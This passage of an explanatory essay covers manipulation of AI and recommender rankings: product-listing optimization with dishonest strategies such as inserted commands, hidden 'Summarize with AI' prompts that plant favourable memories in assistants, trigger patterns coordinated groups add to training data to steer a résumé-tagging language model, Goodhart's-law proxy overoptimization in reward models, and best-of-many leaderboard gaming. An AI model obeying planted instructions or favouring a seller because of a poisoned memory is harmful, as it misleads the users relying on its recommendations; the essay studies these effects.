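The usual advice about writing for AI often fails. Bagga and colleagues collected 13,746 detailed shopping requests, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum about durable products, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. They rewrote one listing at a time and had five models rank the ten. On a test set of 2,000 requests, asking Claude or GPT-5 to optimize the listing raised it by just under 0.6 places on average, while asking GPT-4o-mini lowered it by about 0.4.

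The researchers also tried 15 more specific instructions with GPT-4.1 as the writer. Only four did as well as a simple request to optimize the listing. Advertising language lowered a product by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranker. An authoritative tone, which helped in the tests by Nimase and colleagues, lowered it by up to 1.4 places here. These rankers were newer and had been told to watch for misleading descriptions, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

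Bagga and colleagues then used an automated process to improve the instructions, based on how the rewritten listings ranked. The process started from 15 very different styles but arrived at similar advice each time, which was to keep to the facts, use the words buyers are likely to use, and make the listing easy to scan. Even so, the largest average gain was less than 0.7 places.

The researchers also tested whether manipulation worked better, using 14 dishonest strategies such as inventing awards and inserting commands. The rankers had instructions to flag suspicious products and rank them lower, and the strategies they flagged most tended to drop products the furthest. The researchers then had the automated process look for writing instructions that would produce text that ranked well without getting flagged. It started with a style full of superlatives, which the rankers flagged every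 time, and moved toward careful, neutral prose, which they flagged less than 8% of the time. With GPT-5 as the ranker, products went from losing 4.1 places to gaining 0.5.

Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this defense, gains come from better content rather than manipulation. Their result shows that obvious manipulation is risky. But the ranker has only the descriptions and can't check them against the product, so a false claim in a calm, factual tone might still do well.

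### Instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links

Some companies try to influence what an assistant remembers as well as what it reads. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found that companies had hidden instructions in some of these buttons, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves this in its memory, it may favor the company in later conversations.

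Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries and noted that free tools make them very easy to create. These figures count attempts to change recommendations, so they give little indication of how many recommendations changed.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, commenting on Microsoft's report, compares planting memories with search-engine optimization and expects the practice to become big business (*Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, 2026). The motive is similar, but the effect is harder to observe. Competitors can look up the public pages and rankings that search-engine optimization changes, whereas a planted memory changes the answers one person receives, so a seller who loses that customer has no way to find out why.

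### What happens to sellers who do not optimize

Chu and Hou examined how GEO by some brands affects the rest. Their main experiments again used skincare products. Each list had one well-known brand and nine invented ones, and three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash) made the recommendations. When all ten products had the same price, rating, reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials.

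That advantage was large but easily lost, since reputation mostly served to break ties. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand with a slightly better rating won 64% of the time. The researchers estimated that a rating lead of less than 0.1 stars was enough to win half the time.

When the specifications were equal, the invented brand won 73% of the time if its description cited clinical evidence, which the researchers had made up, compared with about 4% without such claims. Chu and Hou estimate that the made-up evidence was worth as much as 0.17 extra stars. When the description used sales pressure instead, such as a warning that stock was running out, the brand won only 10% to 13% of the time.

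They then varied how many of the nine invented brands made such claims. The well-known brand always kept a neutral description.

| Invented brands making claims | Well-known brand's share of recommendations | Average share of each brand making claims | Share of each other invented brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
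| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | – |

The first brand to make a claim received 80% of the recommendations. As others copied it, the claims no longer distinguished the products, and the models went back to recommending the familiar brand. When all nine brands made claims, each gained less than 1%. Adding an instruction to a résumé also helped less as more applicants did it.

Chu and Hou warn that brands that don't optimize become invisible once their competitors do. In 1,414 trials that included an invented brand without claims, the models never recommended one. But the first row shows that these brands weren't recommended even when nobody optimized, so they had no recommendations to lose. The well-known brand was the one that lost recommendations, and it regained most of them without optimizing.

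The nine invented brands in the table did slightly better when they all made claims than when none did. This doesn't quite fit a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Chu and Hou also describe the situation, because in a prisoner's dilemma each participant does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. The brands would be worse off only if optimizing cost more than a 0.7% share of recommendations is worth, which is plausible, since firms charge for optimization.

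The products in this experiment were identical, so no shopper got a worse one. The danger is greater for an unknown product that is slightly better than its competitors. Without GEO, a small advantage in its rating would often be enough to beat a famous brand. But if a false claim has the same effect as 0.17 extra stars, a competitor could outweigh a real advantage of 0.1 stars by inventing a clinical trial. Chu and Hou did not test this case directly, but their estimates suggest that the honest product would often lose.

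### The platforms' replies and the case for honest rewriting

OpenAI told Mims that it takes steps to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources and covert attempts at influence. A Google spokesman said the company's AI search features rely on ranking systems it has refined for years against tricks such as keyword stuffing, and that Gemini filters its data to prevent large-scale gaming. These replies address spam, but neither company explained how it would recognize a false claim in an ordinary product description. Chu and Hou suggest that platforms should check claims of authority and reserve some visibility for products that have not been optimized.

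OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and says it generates the main answers independently of them. Chu and Hou point out that sellers still have a strong incentive to influence the main answer, which appears above the advertisements.

Some GEO helps shoppers. One request in Bagga and colleagues' data is for an alarm clock that can be set to a different time for each day of the week. If a clock has this function but its listing doesn't mention it, a ranker that relies on the listing will pass over exactly what the shopper wants. If the seller adds the missing fact, the clock is no better than before, but its score becomes more accurate and the system avoids a false rejection.

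Some evidence suggests that sellers can rewrite listings honestly. Three volunteers compared 100 of the optimized listings with the originals and rated their faithfulness at 91 out of 100 on average, with no score below 77. Bagga and colleagues did not measure whether shoppers were happier with their purchases, and they let only one seller rewrite at a time. But true details differ from product to product, so they can keep helping a ranker match products with shoppers even when every seller supplies them. By contrast, the invented clinical trials in Chu and Hou's experiment lost nearly all their value once every brand had one.

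## How users change their behaviour to steer recommendations

Listeners and viewers also change what a recommender records, usually to improve their own feeds. Their clicks, skips and likes decide the scores of the candidates being ranked. People who know that a feed learns from them may like or skip something to influence later suggestions, in which case the log doesn't simply show what they enjoyed.

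### What a recommender wrongly infers

Suppose a music service plays a novelty song to 100 listeners, and 60 of them enjoy it. Twenty of those 60 skip it anyway, because they don't want a week of novelty song recommendations. The 40 who don't enjoy it also skip it, so the service logs 40 full plays and 60 skips. If the service recommends only songs that at least half of listeners finish, it falsely rejects this one, although most listeners enjoyed it and nobody was trying to harm it.

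The same habit can mislead a company that is testing a new recommender. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) points out that users may click "like" more often under the new version because its suggestions are worse and they are trying to correct it. The company would see more engagement and adopt the worse version.

Strategic behavior can also make users' tastes easier to tell apart. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes a model in which users choose what to consume with later recommendations in mind, and the system ends up distinguishing their preferences clearly. But users in that model may exaggerate how they differ from other groups. A jazz fan who also enjoys some pop might skip all pop to keep getting jazz recommendations, and the service would stop suggesting pop songs the fan would have liked.

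### An experiment with a music player

Cen and colleagues built a music player to test whether people behave this way. They recruited 750 people online and kept 657 after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each person had two five-minute sessions, with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, so differences between the groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

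At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the music people like in general. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. A third group got no such information.

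People who heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who heard about listening time. The promise of recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs and to skip three more within the first five seconds. They seem to have hurried through the songs to give the algorithm more information, even though this meant listening less to the ones they enjoyed.

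Some participants may just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But Cen and colleagues note that people who were told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than the uninformed group, although their instructions did not mention those buttons. If participants were acting strategically, those who expected no recommendations should have responded less to information about what the algorithm tracked, but the researchers found no significant difference between them and those who expected recommendations. Habits from real music services might explain this.

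In a survey afterward, the researchers asked whether participants ever "talk" to their own algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behavior, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the study but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. The 47% figure is rough, partly because the question included examples of the behavior. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the reported standard deviation of 19 percentage points suggests that the classifications varied a good deal between sessions.

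### Evidence from real services

A later survey of 591 people, in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), produced similar numbers. Among TikTok users, 53% said they rated content to get more or less of the same kind, as did 54% of Netflix users. When they saw something unwanted, 51% of TikTok users and 31% of Netflix users said they scrolled past it faster than they otherwise would or changed how they treated other content. Someone who gives a bad film a thumbs-down to avoid similar films is also being honest, so these figures don't show how many people mislead a recommender. The 11% of TikTok users who watched or liked things they did not much enjoy, to be polite or to support the creator, are a clearer case of misleading it.

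Users can steer their feeds, at least on TikTok. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on the mobile app. They copied one account's viewing history onto several new accounts, then had these behave differently. In one test, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got a feed with 30.5% cooking. Skipping the videos reduced this to 16%, and pressing "Not Interested" reduced it to 4.75%, about what an account with no history of interest would get. TikTok puts that button in the share menu or behind a long press, so many users may not know about it.

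The researchers repeated the test 15 times, with cooking, fitness and sports betting as the topics. The button worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs. In 11 runs, an account that had skipped a topic for 200 videos and then went back to watching it soon saw significantly more of it than an account that kept skipping. Someone who wants to keep a topic out of their feed may therefore have to skip even the occasional video on it that they would like to watch.

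### How a small group can steer a model

One person's data hardly affects a model trained on millions of people, but a coordinated group can have a large effect. In strategic classification, a selector predicts how people will respond to a rule. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) reverses this setup by having a group of people predict how the selector's algorithm will respond to their data.

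In their model, a share α of users follows an agreed strategy and everyone else behaves as usual. Members add an unusual pattern to their data, such as a rare symbol in a résumé, and attach a label they have chosen, such as "web developer". They succeed if the trained model then gives that label to anything containing the pattern. For a classifier that makes the best possible use of its data, the success rate is at least

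1 − Δ · ξ · (1 − α)/α

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the pattern. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how much more strongly the pattern is associated with another label than with the group's label in ordinary data. The classifier chooses the most common label among examples with the pattern, so the group only has to outnumber the outsiders who share it.

Suppose the group is one user in 1,000, and Δ is 1, the worst case. If one ordinary résumé in 100,000 contains the pattern, the group succeeds at least 99% of the time. The guaranteed success rate falls to 90% if one in 10,000 contains it, and close to zero if one in 1,000 does. In that last case, a group ten times as large would bring the guarantee back to 90%. The formula leaves out a term for classifiers that fit the data less well, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in a 2024 revision.

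Researchers tested whether a small group could steer a language model that tags résumés with IT skills, using 29,783 résumés from a website for freelancers. The group inserted a rarely used dash after every 20 words of its résumés and changed their labels to the target skill. With fewer than 125 altered résumés among the 25,000 used for training, the model nearly always assigned the target skill to new résumés containing the dash, whether or not the person had the skill.

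Workers often can't change the labels an employer or website uses. When the group could edit only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. The model then usually included the target skill among its tags, but did not reliably rank it first. Longer training made the model easier to steer, so a better model can give a small group more power.

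Such groups also have to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues assume that outsiders get part of the benefit without doing any of the work. If success is worth $10 to a member and $8 to an outsider, joining is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2. Fan communities show that groups can overcome this problem. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Zhang (2024) spent two years studying online fans, including 43 organizers who persuade very large numbers of others to join campaigns aimed at algorithms.

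### Fans who reorder playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated fans trying to promote a new song. The simulation used a million real Spotify playlists and a model that the streaming service Deezer had used to suggest songs to continue a playlist. Each fan added the new song to one playlist. The researchers then trained the model and checked how often it recommended the song for playlists it had not seen.

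The song's position in the playlist mattered a great deal. In one strategy, each fan put it right after the rarest song in their playlist. Nearly half the songs in the data appear only once, so the model has almost no other evidence of what should follow them, and a single playlist can determine what it recommends next. Another strategy worked better for large groups. Fans put the song just before the most popular song in their playlists, which concentrated their influence on a few common situations.

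The researchers measured amplification, which is the share of unseen playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans altered. The last column of the table multiplies amplification by the group's share.

| Altered playlists | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after rarest song | Unseen playlists reached, after rarest song |
|---|---|---|---|
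| 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report amplification of up to 25 for groups with as few as 60 playlists. At its best, the strategy earned a song 40 times as many recommendations as an average song received when it appeared equally often in the training data. The fans need to know which songs are rare, but public play counts can substitute fairly well for the service's own data. Using them, a group holding 1% of playlists kept over 85% of the amplification.

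The effect on other songs was small and widely spread. The new song displaced songs at every level of popularity, and no other song lost nearly as many recommendations as the new one gained. Even for groups with more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced a relevant song. A song counted as relevant if the playlist's owner had included it in the part of the playlist that the researchers hid from the model, so the test can't measure the loss of a song that the owner had never heard but would have loved.

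### When several groups act at once

A website may face many campaigns at once. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each promoting its own label. Groups that almost always succeeded on their own did so only about 25% of the time in the worst combinations. Even groups with unrelated goals can interfere with each other, because they all alter the same model. In a second experiment, with film ratings, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

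*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to any number of groups. A group's guaranteed success also depends on how strongly the other groups link its pattern to a different label, weighted by their sizes. Two equal groups that use the same symbol cancel each other out if they want different labels, but work like one group of twice the size if they want the same label. A group can calculate its guarantee with only partial knowledge of the others, but the guarantee is weaker the less it knows.

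In the simulations in *CoSimRec* (2026), coordinated activity gained extra exposure only with some recommenders and datasets. With one recommender, ordinary users saw what coordinated accounts were promoting only if those accounts were connected to the rest of the network, and connections alone were not enough.

### Legitimate influence or manipulation

Fans who edit their own playlists are real users, unlike the fake accounts that some sellers and creators buy. These fans may have no other way to get a new artist noticed. In the playlist study, about 80% of the model's recommendations went to 10% of artists, and a new song with no history had no chance of being recommended, however good it was.

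Coordination can also help people outside the group. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, modeled a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in its ratings. It does not learn the tastes of a small minority, so it recommends popular items to them. If some majority users deliberately give a niche item higher ratings, the minority's taste can become strong enough for the system to learn. The minority then gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones, provided the extra ratings are not so high that the system treats the helpers as niche fans.

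The researchers tested this with data from Goodreads, a book review website. They simulated a campaign for ten niche books and their authors, and recommendations improved for the readers who wanted such books, with little loss of overall accuracy. But the campaign included 80% of the users who mainly read the most popular books, and organizing that many people would be very hard. In the researchers' survey of 100 people, 32 said they had tried to influence other people's feeds, which is much less demanding than joining a coordinated campaign.

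The Goodreads campaign helped because it gave the system information about readers whose tastes it had missed. The playlist strategy works without such information, by putting a song where the model has little other evidence, whether or not the song suits the playlist. It would work as well for a bad song as for a good one, which makes it gaming even if fans use it to correct a false rejection. A good song without organized fans gains nothing and may lose its place to a song that has them.

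Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists, who have far more fans to organize, could also use the method. Amplification falls to about 10 for a group of 20,000 playlists, but the song reaches about 20% of unseen playlists, compared with 0.5% for a newcomer with 200 fans.

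## Why the highest scores need not go to the best candidates

Even if no applicant, seller or fan gamed the system, one that ranked candidates by their scores would still reject many of the best. A score that measures quality imperfectly also reflects luck, and the candidates with the highest scores have usually been luckier than average.

### What a correlation of 0.5 means for the best candidates

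Suppose quality and score both follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the score is no guide to quality and 1 means it ranks everyone perfectly. Both are measured in standard deviations from the pool's average. If the selector takes the top 5% by score, the cutoff is 1.645 and the average score of those selected is 2.06. A candidate's quality is on average 0.5 times their score, so the average quality of those selected is 1.03. A selector who could see quality directly and took the top 5% would get an average quality of 2.06.

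It takes a little more work to find out how many of the truly best 5% get in. Among candidates with the same score *x*, quality varies around an average of 0.5*x* with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.866. A candidate belongs to the best 5% if their quality is above 1.645. The chance of that is 17% for someone exactly at the cut and 43% for someone with a score of 3. The average over everyone above the cut is

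(1/0.05) × ∫ φ(*x*) · Φ((0.5*x* − 1.645)/0.866) d*x* ≈ 0.244

where the integral runs from 1.645 upward, φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. In a pool of 10,000 with 500 places, only 122 of the 500 best candidates get in. The system rejects the other 378, or 76%. About one in eight of the people it selects is below the pool's average. The same calculation for other correlations gives this table.

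| Correlation of score and quality | Average quality of those selected | Share of the best 5% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 76% |
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 1.86 | 36% |

A selector who knows only the score can't do better than this. Choosing at random would find just 25 of the best 500, so the score is still well worth using.

### The optimizer's curse

The selected candidates also tend to be worse than their scores indicate. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. It occurs even if each candidate's score would be right on average over repeated assessments. The chosen candidate scores at least as high as the truly best candidate but is no better. The chosen candidate's score is therefore too high by at least the error in the best candidate's score, which averages zero.

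The simplest examples from the 2006 paper, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, use equally good options. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. The curse is weaker when the options differ in quality. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an overestimate of 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, replacing the original paper's 0.22. In that case the selector picks the best option 73% of the time.

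*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, stresses that the decision may be sound even though the forecast is too optimistic. An employer who hires the top scorer may have made the right choice and still be disappointed.

The usual correction moves each estimate toward the average, and moves it further when the evidence is weaker. With a correlation of 0.5, it halves everyone's score. If all the scores are equally reliable, the order stays the same and the system rejects the same people as before. The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one applicant scores 2.0 on evidence that deserves a weight of 80%, and another scores 2.5 on evidence that deserves 50%. Their corrected scores are 1.6 and 1.25, so the applicant with the lower raw score should get the job.

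This correction makes forecasts more accurate on average, but it sharply lowers the high scores of unusual candidates. Someone whose background is unlike any earlier hire's might score 3 on evidence that deserves a weight of only 20%. The corrected score of 0.6 is a fair guess for such people in general but too low for the excellent ones. Ben-Haim adds that the selector needs to know the probabilities behind these weights and may have no good source for them.

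### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The loss from luck is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, one of four that Manheim and Garrabrant define in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They consider it unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but as Manheim points out, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few people.

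In the extremal variant, the selector picks candidates so far outside the usual range that the old relation between proxy and quality no longer holds. A music service may find that the more often people play a song, the more they like it. If it then promotes the most-played tracks, it may end up promoting recordings of rain that people leave on while they sleep. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such failures either to a model too simple for the extremes or to a real change in how things work there. A selector can allow for luck in advance, but this failure is harder to foresee because ordinary data show no sign of it.

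In the causal variant, the selector's own action breaks the relation. Suppose students who attended a university's optional summer course do well, mainly because keen students sign up. If the university notices that attendees do well and makes the course compulsory for all applicants, it can no longer use attendance to tell who is keen.

Writers disagree about which cases count as this variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the term even to cases that involve only selection. In its example, a scoring model learns to favor long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and then picks answers that are longer but no better. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for cases where the selector intervenes, so they would classify picking long answers as a regressional or extremal failure.

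The adversarial variant requires other people with aims of their own. It includes gaming by candidates, such as hiding keywords in a résumé. Several variants can occur at once.

### When a stricter cut stops helping

If errors follow the normal distribution, a stricter cut always raises the average quality of the people selected. With a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, that average is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for the top 5%, 1.33 for the top 1% and 1.68 for the top 0.1%. It rises only half as fast as the average score.

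Rare, very large errors change this. Suppose 100,000 people apply and each person's score equals their quality exactly, except in 100 files where a software fault adds between 10 and 10,000 points. The fault occurs at random, so the people it affects are average as a group.

| Applicants selected | Faulty files among them | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.43 |
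| 200 | 100 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Reducing the number of places from 5,000 to 1,000 improves the selection. Reducing it further removes good applicants and keeps those with faulty files, until the employer does no better than choosing at random. Choosing only the top ten would not help, because they would be the applicants whose scores the faults had raised most.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In their model, the score is quality plus an unrelated error, and the selector accepts every candidate above a threshold. If quality has no upper limit and large errors become rare fast enough, as they do under the normal distribution, the average quality of accepted candidates rises without limit as the threshold rises. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and their tail is sufficiently heavier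 than that of quality, the average falls back to that of the whole pool as the threshold rises.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same sum of quality and error. It shows that some heavy-tailed errors even make score and quality negatively correlated among the top scores, so that a higher score there is a reason to expect a worse candidate.

We don't know whether scores in most real systems behave like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The scores that one of them gave to 16,000 machine-written passages looked roughly normal, which suggests that its errors were not heavy-tailed, though the researchers could observe only the scores. They did not test hiring or recommendation systems. Their theorems about thresholds also require errors to be independent of quality, which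 they note is probably not true in practice. For instance, an unusual career may make an applicant both better at the job and harder for the software to score.

### Merits that nobody measured

Measuring each candidate many times would average out errors that come from luck, but not errors that arise because the score leaves out part of what makes a candidate good.

Suppose quality is the sum of two independent attributes, *a* and *b*, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The selector scores candidates only on *a*, which it measures perfectly, and takes the top 5%. Quality and score then have a correlation of 0.71, so the system rejects about 60% of the best 5% of candidates.

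The applicant who maintained radar and satellite links on merchant ships might be average in *a*, which covers conventional qualifications, and 3 standard deviations above average in *b*, the ability to repair unfamiliar equipment without help. Her quality is 0 + 3 = 3, which puts her in the top 2% of the pool and above about four-fifths of the people selected. But her score is 0, exactly in the middle, so the employer would have to accept half of all applicants to include her.

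The usual ways of improving a test would not help her. A more precise measurement of *a* would confirm that she is average in it, and the employer would reject her again after a second round of the same test. To select her, the employer would have to measure *b*, at least roughly, but it may not know that *b* exists.

The data may even make *b* seem not worth measuring. If past hires who were strong in *a* were nearly always strong in *b* too, a score based on *a* alone would predict their performance well. It would go wrong mainly for people who are strong in only one of the two, and the records would contain few of them.

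### When measured and unmeasured merits compete

In that example, selecting for *a* leaves *b* at the pool's average. The result is worse if *a* and *b* draw on the same limited resource. If every applicant has had ten years to divide between earning certificates and doing repairs, those with the most certificates will have done the fewest repairs, so a screen that counts certificates will select against practical experience.

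In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied an extreme form of this problem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes use up a shared resource, so they can't all increase forever. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as it can.

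Their first theorem states that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the proof goes, the machine could reduce a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds an invented starting point and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

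| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the total rise together, so the designers have good reason to think the proxy works. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising, from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls below its starting value.

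Here the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. In the second theorem, total value eventually falls below any given level if a missing attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Each further increase in an attribute must usually bring less benefit or require giving up more. If people valued the hundredth unit of revenue as much as the first, optimizing revenue might do no harm.

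The theorem fits recommenders better than résumé screens. A recommender changes what creators make and what users see, so it can keep reducing diversity to gain clicks over time. A résumé screen can only choose among the people who apply, and its losses are closer to those in the ship technician's example. Those losses could approach the theorem's result over many years if people in a profession spent more and more of their training on whatever screens reward.

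Adding the missing attributes to the proxy would not guarantee a good result either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on this model, finds conditions under which a proxy that covers all the attributes people care about can still be disastrous.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step, the person picks the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, lets the machine raise those a little, and chooses again. In the table, this means promoting revenue and engagement at the start but stopping when all four attributes reach 5, so that the total never falls.

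The guarantee requires the machine to move slowly enough for the person to react, and to reduce an unmentioned attribute only to gain something in the proxy. Without the second condition, the machine might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a machine that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, which avoids the problem in theory but is hard to build when nobody has a full list of them.

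The remedy also assumes that the person can see the state of every attribute and judge its value. An employer could use it to notice that recent hires are poor at repairs and add a repair test. It would help little with a merit that no recent hire has and nobody at the company has thought of, especially since employers seldom learn how the people they rejected turned out.

### Evidence from employers and medical journals

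Many employers believe that their own hiring systems reject good candidates. Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 2,200 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a report by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. Of these executives, 88% agreed that their hiring process screens out qualified candidates for high-skill jobs because they don't match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed for middle-skill jobs. For example, some systems reject anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history, whether the person was in prison, ill or caring for a child.

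These figures show that the belief is widespread, but they don't measure how often qualified candidates are rejected. An executive who knows of one such case a year can agree as readily as one who suspects thousands. Most of the executives had never met the rejected candidates, so they were guessing that those people were qualified. Executives who are struggling to fill vacancies may also prefer to blame the software rather than the pay they offer.

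Scientific publishing provides better evidence, because a paper that one journal rejects often appears in another, where anyone can count its citations. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

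The journals' judgments seem to have been informative on average but of little use for finding the most cited papers. Papers that editors rejected at once went on to receive fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and papers with better reviews received more. The journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, so they would have rejected most of the top 14 under almost any system. They would probably have accepted about one of the 14 if they had chosen at random, and about five if their decisions had correlated with later citations at 0.5.

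Citations are also only a proxy for quality, because a paper can attract them by being controversial or by describing a convenient method. Some authors may have improved their papers after the journal rejected a weaker version. The comparison also leaves out the 200 or so manuscripts that were never published, so it cannot show whether any of them were good. On the other hand, papers tend to get more citations when a leading journal publishes them, so the rejected papers reached the top despite a disadvantage.

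### How AI developers use the luck of the draw

A selector who takes the highest score also gives candidates a reason to enter many times. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model, and AI companies advertise high rankings.

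Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the site's image leaderboard, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

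If all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would still differ because each received a limited number of votes. The highest of the 27 scores would be on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value, where a standard error is the typical size of the error in a score. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest of 27 identical models' scores would be roughly 20 points too high on average. A rival that was really 10 points better but entered only once would usually rank lower.

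Singh and colleagues also reported larger gains from simulations, but these are hard to interpret because their summary gives about 100 points for ten versions, while their fuller description gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. They put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This is broadly consistent with the estimate of 20 points, because luck matters less with more votes, and the margins in the experiment with identical models suggest only about 1,000 votes each.

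LMArena also replied that the two identical models had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this noise. More convincingly, LMArena argued that testing helps companies find better versions, which benefits users. Picking the best of 27 different versions raises the score through both real improvement and luck, and the published score does not separate the two.

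Votes cast after a model's release can separate them, because the company did not use those votes to choose the model. But if the site pools old and new votes, the luck fades only gradually. After 3,000 test votes and 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of it would remain.

Meta also benefited from testing a different model from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the leaderboard was customized to appeal to human voters. The Arena then added the public version to its site. Meta's advantage was closer to gaming than to luck, since voters had judged a model that the public could not download.

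Arena has since changed its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked a score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release, and it removes the mark once enough new votes come in. Arena now also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a model listed shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical.

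Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to strictly limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The site's more recent policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private versions, reports their results only to the company, and lets the company withdraw them. A company can therefore still test 27 versions and release the luckiest, but that version's score carries a warning until new votes have had time to correct it.

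## Why a system does not learn about the good candidates it rejects

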